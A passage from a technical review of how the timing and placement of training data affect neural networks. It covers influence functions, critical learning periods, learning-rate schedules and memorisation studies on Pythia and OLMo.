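*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that such changes are a general feature of neural networks, which tend to learn in stages. Tracking these changes requires an influence score that works at any checkpoint, including those far from a minimum, where the classical formula does not apply.

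### Influence as a covariance of losses

They use the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted to single checkpoints. It replaces the one trained model with a probability distribution over models near the checkpoint θ_c:

p(θ) ∝ exp( −Σ ℓᵢ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ_c‖² )

The first term favours models with a low total loss on the training data. The second keeps them close to the checkpoint, and γ sets how close. If example i gets more weight in the sum, models that do badly on it become less probable. The average test loss then changes at a rate of −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_test), where the covariance measures how the two losses vary together across the distribution. Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so to first order

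**influence of i ≈ Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_test)**

An example therefore has a positive influence if nearby models that do better on it also tend to do better on the test item. (Both papers use the opposite sign.) When the total loss has a single well-defined minimum, the leading term of this covariance is the classical influence function.

To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues start at the checkpoint and take many noisy gradient steps, with a constant pull back towards it. They record every example's loss along the way. On CIFAR-10, the scores predicted the results of retraining on random subsets about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula. On a fine-tuned language model, Pythia-14M, the scores did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from the distribution.

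An example's score at a checkpoint does not depend on whether or when the run has used the example. For an unseen example, Lee, Smith and colleagues interpret the score as the effect of introducing it. A curve of scores across checkpoints therefore shows how the model's sensitivity to an example changes, not how much each past exposure contributed.

### Why influence could peak or change sign

The prediction that influence changes in stages comes from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings can fit the data equally well. After n examples, each region of parameter space has a score of roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the region's lowest average loss and λ measures its complexity. Most of the probability goes to the region with the lowest score. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ 10 lower. The simpler solution has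 more probability until n reaches about 9,100, after which the more accurate one does.

Near the switch, both regions have substantial probability. Call them phases U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The law of total covariance splits the influence into two parts:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_test) = π_U Cov_U + π_V Cov_V + π_U π_V (μᵢ,U − μᵢ,V)(μ_test,U − μ_test,V)

Cov_U and Cov_V are the covariances within each phase, and each μ is an average loss in one phase. The last term appears because both losses change when the model switches phase. It is largest in size when the phases are equally likely.

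For example, suppose the training example's average loss falls from 2.0 in phase U to 1.0 in phase V. Test item 1's average loss also falls, from 1.5 to 1.2, and its covariance with the example is 0.02 within U and −0.01 within V. Test item 2's average loss rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and its covariance with the example is 0.02 within each phase.

| Probability of phase V | Influence on item 1 | Influence on item 2 |
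|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | −0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | −0.055 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | −0.007 |
| 1 | −0.010 | 0.020 |

The influence on item 1 peaks in the middle of the transition and ends up negative because the phases differ. The influence on item 2 is negative only during the transition. Neither pattern is inevitable, because the last term is zero if the training example or the test item has the same average loss in both phases.

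The argument describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee, Smith and colleagues say the main gap in their theory is that its link to SGD is unproven. This gap matters especially for questions of timing, because a Bayesian posterior multiplies one factor per example and so does not depend on the order of the data. Order can affect the checkpoint scores only through the parameters that SGD reached. A network trained with SGD is also at a single point during a transition, and samples drawn near that point may never reach a second phase.

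### Dog and sparrow in a small network

Lee, Smith and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The features form a hierarchy that separates animals from plants, mammals from birds, and dogs from cats. According to earlier theory, each distinction starts with a small strength g₀ in the network and grows along an S-shaped curve to its full strength s, reaching half of s at time (τ/2s)·ln(s/g₀ − 1), where τ is a constant. Broad distinctions have a larger s, so the network learns to separate animals from plants first.

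While the network was learning that distinction, training on the dog lowered its loss on the sparrow. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog raised that loss, and this effect peaked around when the network's internal representations of the two groups split. The same pattern appeared in the Bayesian scores, in a formula derived from the known learning curves, and in a retraining test. For that test, the experimenters left the dog out of the whole run and compared the sparrow's loss with that of the original run at each point in training.

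The agreement is good evidence that influence on the current model can change sign, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation. The published curve uses the sampling settings that best matched retraining, though the match changed smoothly as the settings varied. A damped version of the classical influence function, computed at each checkpoint, also showed the pattern, even though its calculation involves no second phase.

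Every update in these runs used all eight examples, so there was no data order to vary. To test timing more directly, Lee, Smith and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 epochs, varying the starting point across runs in steps of 200 epochs. They added up the change in another example's loss over those 100 epochs. Removing the dog raised the cat's loss most around epoch 3,000 and lowered it most around epoch 6,000, which matched the extremes of the influence curve. The sparrow's most sensitive period came earlier, as expected from the order in which the network learns the distinctions.

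The measurement stops when the dog returns, so it does not give the effect on the finished model. The window scores in MathaMAGICal have the same limitation. The final effect in the eight-object network is probably close to zero, because the dog comes back for the rest of training and the network can fit all eight objects exactly.

An update can lower a test item's loss at first but leave it higher at the end of training. Suppose two runs of the one-number model start at θ = 0, and only the first makes an update on the dog. Immediately after that update, the sparrow's loss is 0.255 lower in the first run. Both runs then make twenty updates on the average of the two losses, again with a learning rate of 0.1. θ reaches 1.793 in the first run and 1.757 in the second. Both values are now too high for the sparrow, so its loss is 0.028 higher in the first run. The formula for a single exposure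 allows for this reversal because it uses the test item's gradient at the end of training, whereas a score at the checkpoint uses the gradient at that time, which has the opposite sign. The three phases that Wang and colleagues found concern influence on the final model, so a peak in a checkpoint score need not coincide with any of them.

### Token types in language models

Lee, Smith and colleagues also computed the scores between individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, at checkpoints of Pythia-14M. They grouped the tokens by their role in the text and averaged the scores between groups. Each score was a correlation, which removes differences in how much the tokens' losses vary, so the curves do not show how large the effects on loss would be.

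Very early in training, learning from opening delimiters, such as opening brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed. When brackets were separated by type, opening and closing brackets of the same type came to have this helpful effect on each other as training went on if they were curly, square or angle brackets, but not if they were parentheses. Opening delimiters came to have a pattern of influence like that of the beginnings and middles of words, while the pattern for closing delimiters was like that of word endings.

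The clearest result concerned induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. From about step 128, training on tokens that could be predicted this way improved the model's predictions of other such tokens. This influence grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, it rose sharply just after the model began to form induction heads, the components that do the copying.

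Induction is the only one of these results that the researchers checked by training new models. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. The window began at step 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000, depending on the run, and all runs shared the same initialisation and data order. In the two earliest windows, the extra weight delayed induction heads or stopped stable ones from forming. At step 2,000 it made little difference at first, but the heads stayed strong for longer after their peak. At steps 4,000 and 5,000 it made the heads form sooner. They could form as early as step 5,000, compared with about 7,000 in the unmodified run. The scores from the unmodified run had been rising quickly during these later windows.

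This is better evidence about timing than the 100-epoch removals, because the experimenters kept tracking the models after each window ended. But they report only one run per window, with no repeats using other random seeds, and they measured the strength of the induction heads rather than test loss. The experiment changed the weight of a whole class of tokens, so it does not show that a similar test would confirm the delimiter results or the scores for individual examples.

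Extra weight at the start does not always delay induction. *Patterning* (2026) reports that amplifying induction patterns in a small language model's data produced earlier and stronger induction heads, while suppressing them prevented the heads from forming. The experimenters set the weights once, at the start of training. If the weights stayed the same, they also applied during the later, receptive period, which could explain the different result.

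*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the samples with the most influence on Pythia-14M's induction heads were spread evenly over the training steps, with no sign of a special period. This is compatible with the model being more receptive at some stage of training if the influence scores mainly reflect what a sample contains, since shuffled training data should have useful samples throughout.

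### Which data move the model towards its final state

Researchers can also study stages without choosing a test item. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) score an example by how much its update reduces the squared distance to the run's final parameters. If an update moves the parameters by Δ, the reduction is 2Δ·d − ‖Δ‖², where d is the vector from the current parameters to the final ones.

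They estimated these scores for 18 training runs of Pythia models. Literature text was better aligned with the direction of the final parameters early in training, while science and computing text was better aligned later. For most of the first 70,000 steps of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's training, at most about 1% of examples pointed away from the final parameters, but this share rose to 8–10% near the end.

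The ranking of examples depends on the chosen endpoint. Using the checkpoint at step 140,000 instead of the final one at 143,000 hardly changed the ranking, but much earlier endpoints gave very different rankings. The estimates are also less reliable early in training. On the smallest model, their rank correlation with exact scores was 0.59 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 0.95 after step 100,000. When Nishida and colleagues instead compared each example's gradient with that of a validation set, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear. The scores describe the path a run took and do not show that the model would have been worse without those examples.

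### Critical learning periods

Researchers studied temporary changes to training data well before these scores existed, often by measuring the finished model. In animals, a critical period is a time early in life when poor sensory input causes lasting damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in image classifiers in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). They blurred all the CIFAR-10 training images for the first part of training, then trained for 160 more epochs on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, by up to a factor of three.

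Achille and colleagues also blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and late blurring had little or no effect. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm, and replacing the images with noise did less harm than blurring them. They suggest that the network learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist, but learns nothing about natural images from noise.

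Critical periods also appeared with a constant learning rate and with Adam, so a falling learning rate can't be the only reason late changes mattered less. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) then reproduced them in linear networks similar to the one that learned about dogs and sparrows. The network had two parallel pathways, either of which could learn the task. When one pathway was blocked for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature and kept them. Blocking the pathway in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect.

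In that experiment, the two pathways together still learned the correct output, so the lasting effect was on how the network divided the work between them. In a separate experiment on filling in missing matrix entries, Kleinman and colleagues found that early training on some tasks also worsened results on a later one.

Critical periods do not appear in every network. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the same amount of data from two languages, mixed from the start or one after the other. Models trained on the second language later learned it as well as or better than models trained on both throughout. They also forgot the first language once training on it stopped. Human-like critical periods appeared only when the experimenters penalized changes to the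 parameters that mattered for the first language after the models had learned it.

*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work gave no systematic way to find the epoch at which a critical period occurs, and proposes one. The aim is to save computation by stopping compute-intensive training techniques once the period has passed. All these experiments changed large amounts of data for many epochs or blocked part of the network, so they do not establish that a single early example has a lasting effect.

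## Experiments that place the same data at different points in training

The blurring experiments changed both what a network saw and when it saw it. Several groups have changed only the timing, by training language models on the same text at different points and comparing the results. Some measured how well the model remembered the text, and others measured whether the text improved the model's abilities. All of them varied the timing of large collections of text, not single documents.

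### Sensitive text in six windows

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text to which they had added book passages, biographies, court cases, chat logs and test questions. They chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer possible counts for the smaller collections. The texts that appeared 0 times show how well a model predicts such material without having seen it. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the 100 billion used in training.

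The timing experiment used six models with 1 billion parameters, each of which received the inserted text during only one part of training. Four models each received it in a different quarter, and the other two received it in the first or second half. The tests found no memorisation in the finished model that had received all the text in the first quarter. The model that received it in the last quarter memorised more than one that had received the same text throughout training. Intermediate checkpoints show that a model can forget the text once it stops receiving copies.

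Comparing one quarter with another is a fair test of timing, because the copies are equally dense in each. The comparison with the model trained on copies throughout the run is less fair, because copies confined to the last quarter are closer together as well as later. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 98 million tokens if they all fall within a quarter, and about once every 390 million if they cover the whole run. This spacing may matter, since models with 8 billion parameters and the same number of copies memorised less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion.

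Wei, Godbole and colleagues advise developers to place sensitive data early in training and to dilute it in a larger corpus. Early placement can help only with text that a developer has recognised as sensitive, and the benefit may disappear if the same information appears again later. Their tests give only a lower bound on memorisation, so a stronger attack might recover text that these tests did not.

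### Learning and forgetting invented facts

Text seen late in training could be easier to remember because a more mature model learns it better, because the learning rate is different, or because less training follows. To help separate these explanations, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked how well models at different stages remembered new facts over the same number of steps after seeing them. The researchers resumed pretraining from checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They kept the saved optimizer state and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In one condition, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, the repeats were paraphrases, and in a third, the passage appeared only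 once.

Chang and colleagues measured the log probability that the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence. Momentum spreads the effect of an exposure over several updates, so they recorded the largest gain in log probability over the next 50 steps. This gain was no larger at later checkpoints, even when all three checkpoints used the same constant learning rate.

Between t₁ and t₂ steps after this peak, the share of the gain that remained fell by about a·log(t₂/t₁), where a is the rate of forgetting. The model therefore lost about as much between 100 and 200 steps after the peak as between 1,000 and 2,000. The table gives a for passages with exact repeats.

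| What the test sentence required | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the exact sentence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of it | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Combining several sentences | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Forgetting was slowest at the last checkpoint, but this difference disappeared when all three checkpoints used the same constant learning rate. Chang and colleagues therefore attribute the slower forgetting to the lower learning rate late in training. When the repeats were paraphrased, the pattern was less consistent, and forgetting on the questions that combined several sentences was fastest at the last checkpoint.

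These results suggest that Hubble's models remembered late text better mainly because less training followed it. But the earliest OLMo checkpoint had already seen more tokens than Hubble's six timing models saw in their entire runs, so the OLMo experiment cannot rule out that a model learns facts less well during its first few billion tokens of training.

Forgetting could also explain why the spacing between repetitions matters. If a model loses the gain from one exposure before the next, repetition never builds a lasting memory. Chang and colleagues suggest this as a reason language models know so little about rarely mentioned subjects. How far apart exposures can be without this loss depends on how the model is trained. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 gave larger immediate gains but faster forgetting.

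The order in which a model saw its data can also be visible in its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages, each with different data and lasting five epochs. For each stage, it averaged the model's activations on test prompts about that stage's data. In each of the four runs shown, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A direction computed from only the last two stages also put the earlier ones in the correct order. The experiment tested whether an observer could read the training order from the activations, and did not measure how much each stage contributed to the model's performance.

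### Saving the best data for last

Developers usually want good data to have a lasting effect, so they train many language models on broad web text first and on a smaller, curated collection at the end, in a phase often called mid-training. But the learning rate is usually falling towards zero by then, which tends to reduce the curated data's effect.

Early experiments on ordering gave weak results. *QuRating* (2024) reports two models trained on the same 30 billion tokens, one starting with the texts that required the least expertise and the other with those that required the most. Compared with random order, the low-to-high order raised the average score on test tasks by 0.6%, and the high-to-low order raised it by 0.5%. Only the low-to-high order improved the model's predictions of new text.

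In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the order of the data and the learning rate schedule separately. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by a quality score. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, fell along a cosine curve, or stayed constant until roughly the last fifth of training and then fell (a warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, schedule). Both falling schedules ended at 1/300 of the peak rate.

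At a constant learning rate, sorting the training data from low to high quality gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality validation text than random order. The advantage shrank when the learning rate fell for longer or to a lower value, and random order did better under the cosine schedule. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The constant-rate results use an average of the last six checkpoints, with more weight on later ones.

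| Learning rate | Random order | Low to high quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13% | 49.73% | +0.60 |
| WSD | 50.56% | 50.34% | −0.22 |
| Constant, with checkpoint averaging | 49.94% | 50.95% | +1.01 |

The benchmark results only partly match the validation loss, because sorting slightly improved benchmark scores under the cosine schedule. Gaps of half a point could easily be noise.

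Lowering the learning rate and averaging the final checkpoints both reduce the random movement that each batch causes, but lowering the rate also reduces what the model learns from the last data, and averaging preserves more of it. A plain average of six checkpoints keeps a sixth of the change between the fifth and the sixth, while the falling schedules end at 1/300 of the peak learning rate. Lowering the rate less is a compromise. The best final rate was about a third of the peak for sorted data and close to zero for randomly ordered data. *Puro-2B* (2026), a recipe for a small language model, later adopted sorted data with a constant rate and checkpoint averaging.

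A two-phase experiment suggests that preserving the best data only partly explains the benefit of sorting by quality. Luo and colleagues trained on 29 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then on 5 billion tokens of better text, using a constant learning rate and checkpoint averaging. The average score was 47.71% with random order within each phase, 47.45% with only the better text sorted, and 48.69% with both phases sorted, so the improvement depended on sorting the ordinary text too. Luo and colleagues suggest that putting the worst of the ordinary text first gives the model time to forget it. If so, sorting makes use of the same forgetting seen in Hubble's timing runs.

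The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller comparison of four runs, which used either a WSD or a cosine learning-rate schedule, with or without a larger share of curated data in the last 10% of training. With WSD, which lowered the learning rate over the same 10%, the extra curated data gave the best score of the four. With cosine, it gave a slightly lower score than leaving the data unchanged. Both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak rate, but cosine was already close to that value when the share of curated data rose. If the WSD decay was linear, its average rate over the last 10% was about five times that of cosine.

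### Why the best placement can reverse

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the most extensive test of this interaction, with more than 250 runs. Its main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then trained it on 21 billion more tokens, of which a fixed share (10%, 25% or 48%) was mathematical text. They either put all the mathematical text at the end or started it earlier and mixed it with web text, and they repeated these placements under different learning-rate schedules.

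When the learning rate fell throughout this additional training, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss. The same reversal appeared with a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

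The earlier example of estimating a mean shows how this can happen. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and curated examples make up a tenth of its data. The table gives their total weight in the final estimate when the learning rate starts at 0.01.

| Placement of the curated data | Constant rate | Rate falls to zero over the whole run | Rate falls to zero from when curated data arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
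| Last 10% of steps, unmixed | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Last 20%, half of each batch | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Last 50%, a fifth of each batch | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Whole run, a tenth of each batch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a constant learning rate, later examples have more weight because fewer updates follow them, so concentrating the curated data at the end works best. If the rate falls over the whole run, it averages only 0.0005 in the last 10% of steps. Starting the curated data earlier then gives them larger updates, which outweighs the extra fading from the updates that follow. In the last column, the rate is still high when the curated data arrive, so placing them unmixed at the end works best again. The same was true of the 630-million-parameter model under that schedule.

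The estimate of a mean leaves out the benefit of reducing noise. In the table, a constant learning rate always gives curated data at least as much weight as a falling rate does. But the 630-million-parameter model reached a lower loss on mathematics when the rate started falling as the mathematics data arrived than when it stayed constant. The mixture-of-experts model did better with the constant rate.

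Both models performed better still when the learning rate stayed high after the mathematics data was added and fell only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that compared decay lengths, the best decay covered between 10% and 40% of the period that included curated data. This gave the curated data time to affect the model at a high learning rate before the short final decay reduced the noise.

### Predicting where good data should go

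Testing many placements takes a lot of compute, so Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, looked for a way to predict the best one. They trained a model on randomly ordered text, then measured the finished model's loss on each training batch. Plotting this loss against the time when the model trained on each batch gives the training re-evaluation curve. The curve is lowest for the batches the model retained best, and they hypothesize that good data should go at those points in training.

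To test this, they trained thirty models with 610 million parameters, each on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a mixture rich in computer code. They used three learning-rate schedules and trained ten models under each, placing the code-rich text in a different tenth of training for each model. Under every schedule, the loss on similar text was lowest when the code-rich text came at the lowest part of the curve.

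One schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The code-rich text helped most when placed before this cut, although the ordinary training loss fell steadily after it. Lowering the rate can reduce noise and reveal progress the model made earlier, so a rapidly falling loss does not mean that the model is learning much from the data it is currently seeing.

Bergsma and colleagues predict the normalised shape of the curve with the formula

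predicted loss = 1 − √c(t) · tᵐ

where t is the fraction of training completed. The term c(t) is an update's final weight under AdamW's learning rate and weight decay, which an earlier section described. The factor tᵐ represents additional fading as training changes the model, and a larger m means that early data fade more. Immediately after a cut to 1% of the peak rate, c(t) is about a hundred times smaller than just before it, so the predicted curve rises sharply.

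They used models with 111 million parameters to estimate how m depends on the training settings, then predicted the curves of models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. The correlation between the predicted and measured shapes was about 0.98. Large changes to the decay rates of Adam's running averages of gradients and squared gradients hardly altered the curves. This is consistent with those averages covering only a short part of a training run.

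The curve predicts where in a run good data would work best, given the optimizer settings. A lower curve in one run than in another is only a weak sign that placing good data there would work better. The curve does not measure influence, because nobody removes a batch to see what changes.

Bergsma and colleagues also applied the method to a null result from Llama 3. Its developers had tried ending training on practice problems for a mathematics test, which helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, this phase lasted about three updates, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. Bergsma and colleagues argue that such small updates had almost no effect on the model. The larger model may also have had less to gain from the practice problems, and only a rerun at a higher learning rate could distinguish between these explanations.

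In their largest placement test, they gave a 3.9-billion-parameter model 18 billion tokens of additional training. At all three learning rates they tried, mathematical data worked better when placed halfway through than at the end. The effects were small, and at the highest rate even the better placement left the model worse at mathematics than before the additional training.

### How far one explanation goes

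The formula for a single exposure explains much of this evidence. The influence of early data can fade during later training, and data seen at the very end produce only small updates if the learning rate has decayed. The best position is where these two effects together reduce the data's influence least, so it depends on the learning-rate schedule.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, give another reason to save good data for the end. In their theory, good and bad examples teach the same thing, but bad ones have more random error. With a constant learning rate η, the expected loss above the best possible value after training for time T is roughly proportional to

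T⁻ˢ + η ∫ K(T − t) · σ²(t)/b(t) dt

The first term falls as the model learns, at a rate set by s. The integral adds up the damage from noise over the whole of training, where σ²(t) is the amount of error in the data at time t, b(t) is the batch size, and K is smaller the more training follows time t. Errors near the end do the most damage because there is little training left to average them out. With a constant batch size, the cleanest data should therefore come last, even though the model learns no more from them there than it would earlier.

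The benefit of late placement can disappear if the batch size grows towards the end of training. Larger batches average out more of the error and use up the clean data faster. At one particular growth rate, these effects make every placement work equally well.

Zhu and colleagues tested a recipe that follows from the theory during mid-training of a 15-billion-parameter model. They lowered the batch size when better data arrived and raised it again at the end. Average accuracy was 1.70 points higher than with a WSD schedule, but the test compared ways of using the data, not different positions for it in training.

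At a constant learning rate, fading and noise both make good data more useful when it comes late, so their effects are hard to separate in experiments that measure only the final loss. The experiments with invented facts and with Hubble's inserted texts give more direct evidence of fading, because they measured whether the model still remembered particular content.

Neither explanation covers how early data affects what a model can learn later. For example, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues pretrained one model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same arithmetic data. The model pretrained on code learned far more, and it could have this advantage without remembering any particular program.

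## Evidence on memorisation from a single training run

Retraining the largest models for every placement of an example is too expensive, so two studies instead looked for effects of timing in the existing Pythia runs, and reached opposite conclusions. Both measured how well a model had memorised its own training text, so the test item was the training example itself.

### Counting memorised sequences

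*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that saw their training data in the same order. Some of the researchers had expected a model to memorise more of the data it saw late in training, because less training remained to integrate that data into its general representation of language. To test this, they gave the finished 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly.

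They then divided the sequences, in training order, into batches of 512 and counted the memorised ones in each. The counts closely fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a constant rate. This held for both the full dataset and a version without near-duplicates. They concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation, and that developers can't prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training.

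The test could easily miss a moderate trend. Biderman and colleagues judged the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the counts by size and compares them with the values a Poisson distribution predicts. Sorting discards the position of each batch, so shuffling the batches would give the same plot. A trend over training would show up only as extra spread in the counts.

Suppose the average number of memorised sequences per batch rises steadily from 4 at the start of training to 6 at the end. The counts would have a standard deviation of 2.31, compared with 2.24 if the average stayed at 5, and the two plots would look almost the same. Averaging the counts in each half of training would give 4.5 and 5.5. With about 143,000 batches in each half, that difference is more than a hundred times its standard error. A much stronger effect would be visible in the plot. For example, an average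 of 2 in the first half and 8 in the second would raise the standard deviation to 3.74.

Counting only exact matches also hides smaller changes. If training raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.1 to 0.3 while another token has 0.4, the model still picks the wrong one and the sequence isn't counted. The count also includes text the model could have completed without training on it, such as a predictable list. The position of such text in the training order should matter little.

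### Estimating what would have happened without the exposure

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) studies the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated data. It defines memorisation as a text's log-likelihood under the model minus what it would have been if the model hadn't trained on that text. Because the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this difference is the training example's influence on itself. The paper measures the difference at checkpoint c and averages it over the texts used at step g. The averages for all pairs of g and c form the model's memorisation profile.

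The checkpoints give the log-likelihood of each text after training, but not the value it would have had without the exposure. To estimate the missing value, they use difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. It compares how much the trained texts improved with how much held-out texts improved over the same period:

**effect(g, c) ≈ (trained at c − trained before g) − (held-out at c − held-out before g)**

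Each term is an average log-likelihood. For example:

| | Before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | −100 | −90 | +10 |
| Held-out text | −101 | −95 | +6 |

The held-out text improved by 6 because the model got better at language in general, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 10 − 6 = 4. Comparing the two groups only at checkpoint c would give 5, which includes the one-point lead that the batch already had.

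The estimate relies on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that without the exposure, the trained batch would have improved by the same average amount as the held-out text. The second, no anticipation, is that the exposure had no effect before it happened. Random shuffling makes parallel trends plausible, and the two groups don't need to be equally easy to predict. Parallel trends would fail if, for example, the batch contained more code than the held-out text and the model was improving faster on code.

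Subtracting each text's earlier score also reduces noise, because some texts are always much harder to predict than others. If the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the change is a tenth of the variance of a single score.

### What the profiles show

Lesci and colleagues analysed six models over the first pass through the data, which took 95,000 of the 143,000 training steps. They sampled 100 sequences from each block of 1,000 steps and compared them with 2,000 held-out sequences. Checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart, so the measure of immediate memorisation includes some forgetting.

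Immediate memorisation was stronger early in training and declined along with the learning rate. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had no detectable memorisation beyond the first checkpoint after an exposure. In the other models, the average effect stopped falling about 25,000 steps after the exposure. The memorisation profile of the 410-million-parameter model predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model well. The profiles of the two smallest models were less predictive, possibly because their training was unstable.

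At step 95,000, the effect was largest for the most recent blocks and no longer statistically significant for many earlier ones. This agrees with Hubble's timing runs, in which text confined to the first quarter of training left no detectable memorisation. But an estimate from 100 sequences can miss a small remaining effect. The average that levelled off after 25,000 steps pools many blocks, so it can detect smaller effects than an estimate from a single block.

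Lesci and colleagues suggest that updates at a high learning rate store new text strongly but also overwrite old text, while later, smaller updates do less of both. They advise developers to place text early in training if the model should not memorise it. Biderman and colleagues also recommend putting such text at the beginning, but only because developers could then notice unwanted memorisation before the run ends.

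### Why the two studies disagree

In a footnote, Lesci and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from different measures of memorisation and different statistical methods. Their results partly support this. When they replaced log-likelihood with the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, they mostly failed to detect even immediate memorisation in the 410-million-parameter model. However, they did not repeat the exact-match count, so they did not test the explanation directly.

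Both findings could be correct. A gain of 4 in log-likelihood makes a text about 55 times as likely, but the model may still be very unlikely to reproduce it word for word. Timing could therefore change the average likelihood of the training text while having little effect on the number of exact matches. Plotting the exact matches against the training step would show whether timing affects them.

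Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, ran a similar test with likelihoods on Pythia and OLMo models. They wanted to tell whether one model derives from another by checking whether its likelihoods follow the other's training order. Texts seen later in training tended to have higher likelihoods. The likelihoods of an independently trained Pythia model had almost no correlation with the same order, so the later texts were not simply easier to predict.

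The correlations were weak, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 takes about 40,000 sequences to reach two standard errors from zero, so a real effect of timing can be undetectable in a small sample. The effect can also last a long time, as the order of OLMo's first pass through its data was still detectable after 544 billion further tokens of training.

Lesci and colleagues left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the documented data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues help to explain this mismatch. They later found strong evidence that the model had trained on the data with duplicates, contrary to its documentation.

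### How a finished model can hide forgetting

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that timing can matter a great deal during training but make almost no difference in the finished model. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a stage of 23,852 updates in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert into the training data. The control was the official run, which used the same data in the same order except for the passages that the inserted documents replaced.

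This is also a difference of differences, but it compares two runs instead of two points in one run. For each document, they subtracted the log-likelihood under the official model from the log-likelihood under the new one, and then subtracted the same difference for its held-out partner. For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single exposure raised the final log-likelihood by an average of 0.022 per token.

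Comparing checkpoints from both runs showed how the effect changed after each insertion. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| When the document was inserted | Effect per token soon afterwards | Share remaining at the end | Final effect per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

Early documents had a much larger initial effect than late ones but then lost about four-fifths of it, while late documents kept most of their small initial effect. In a test of only the finished model, timing would seem to hardly matter. The true initial effects were probably larger than measured, because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after insertion.

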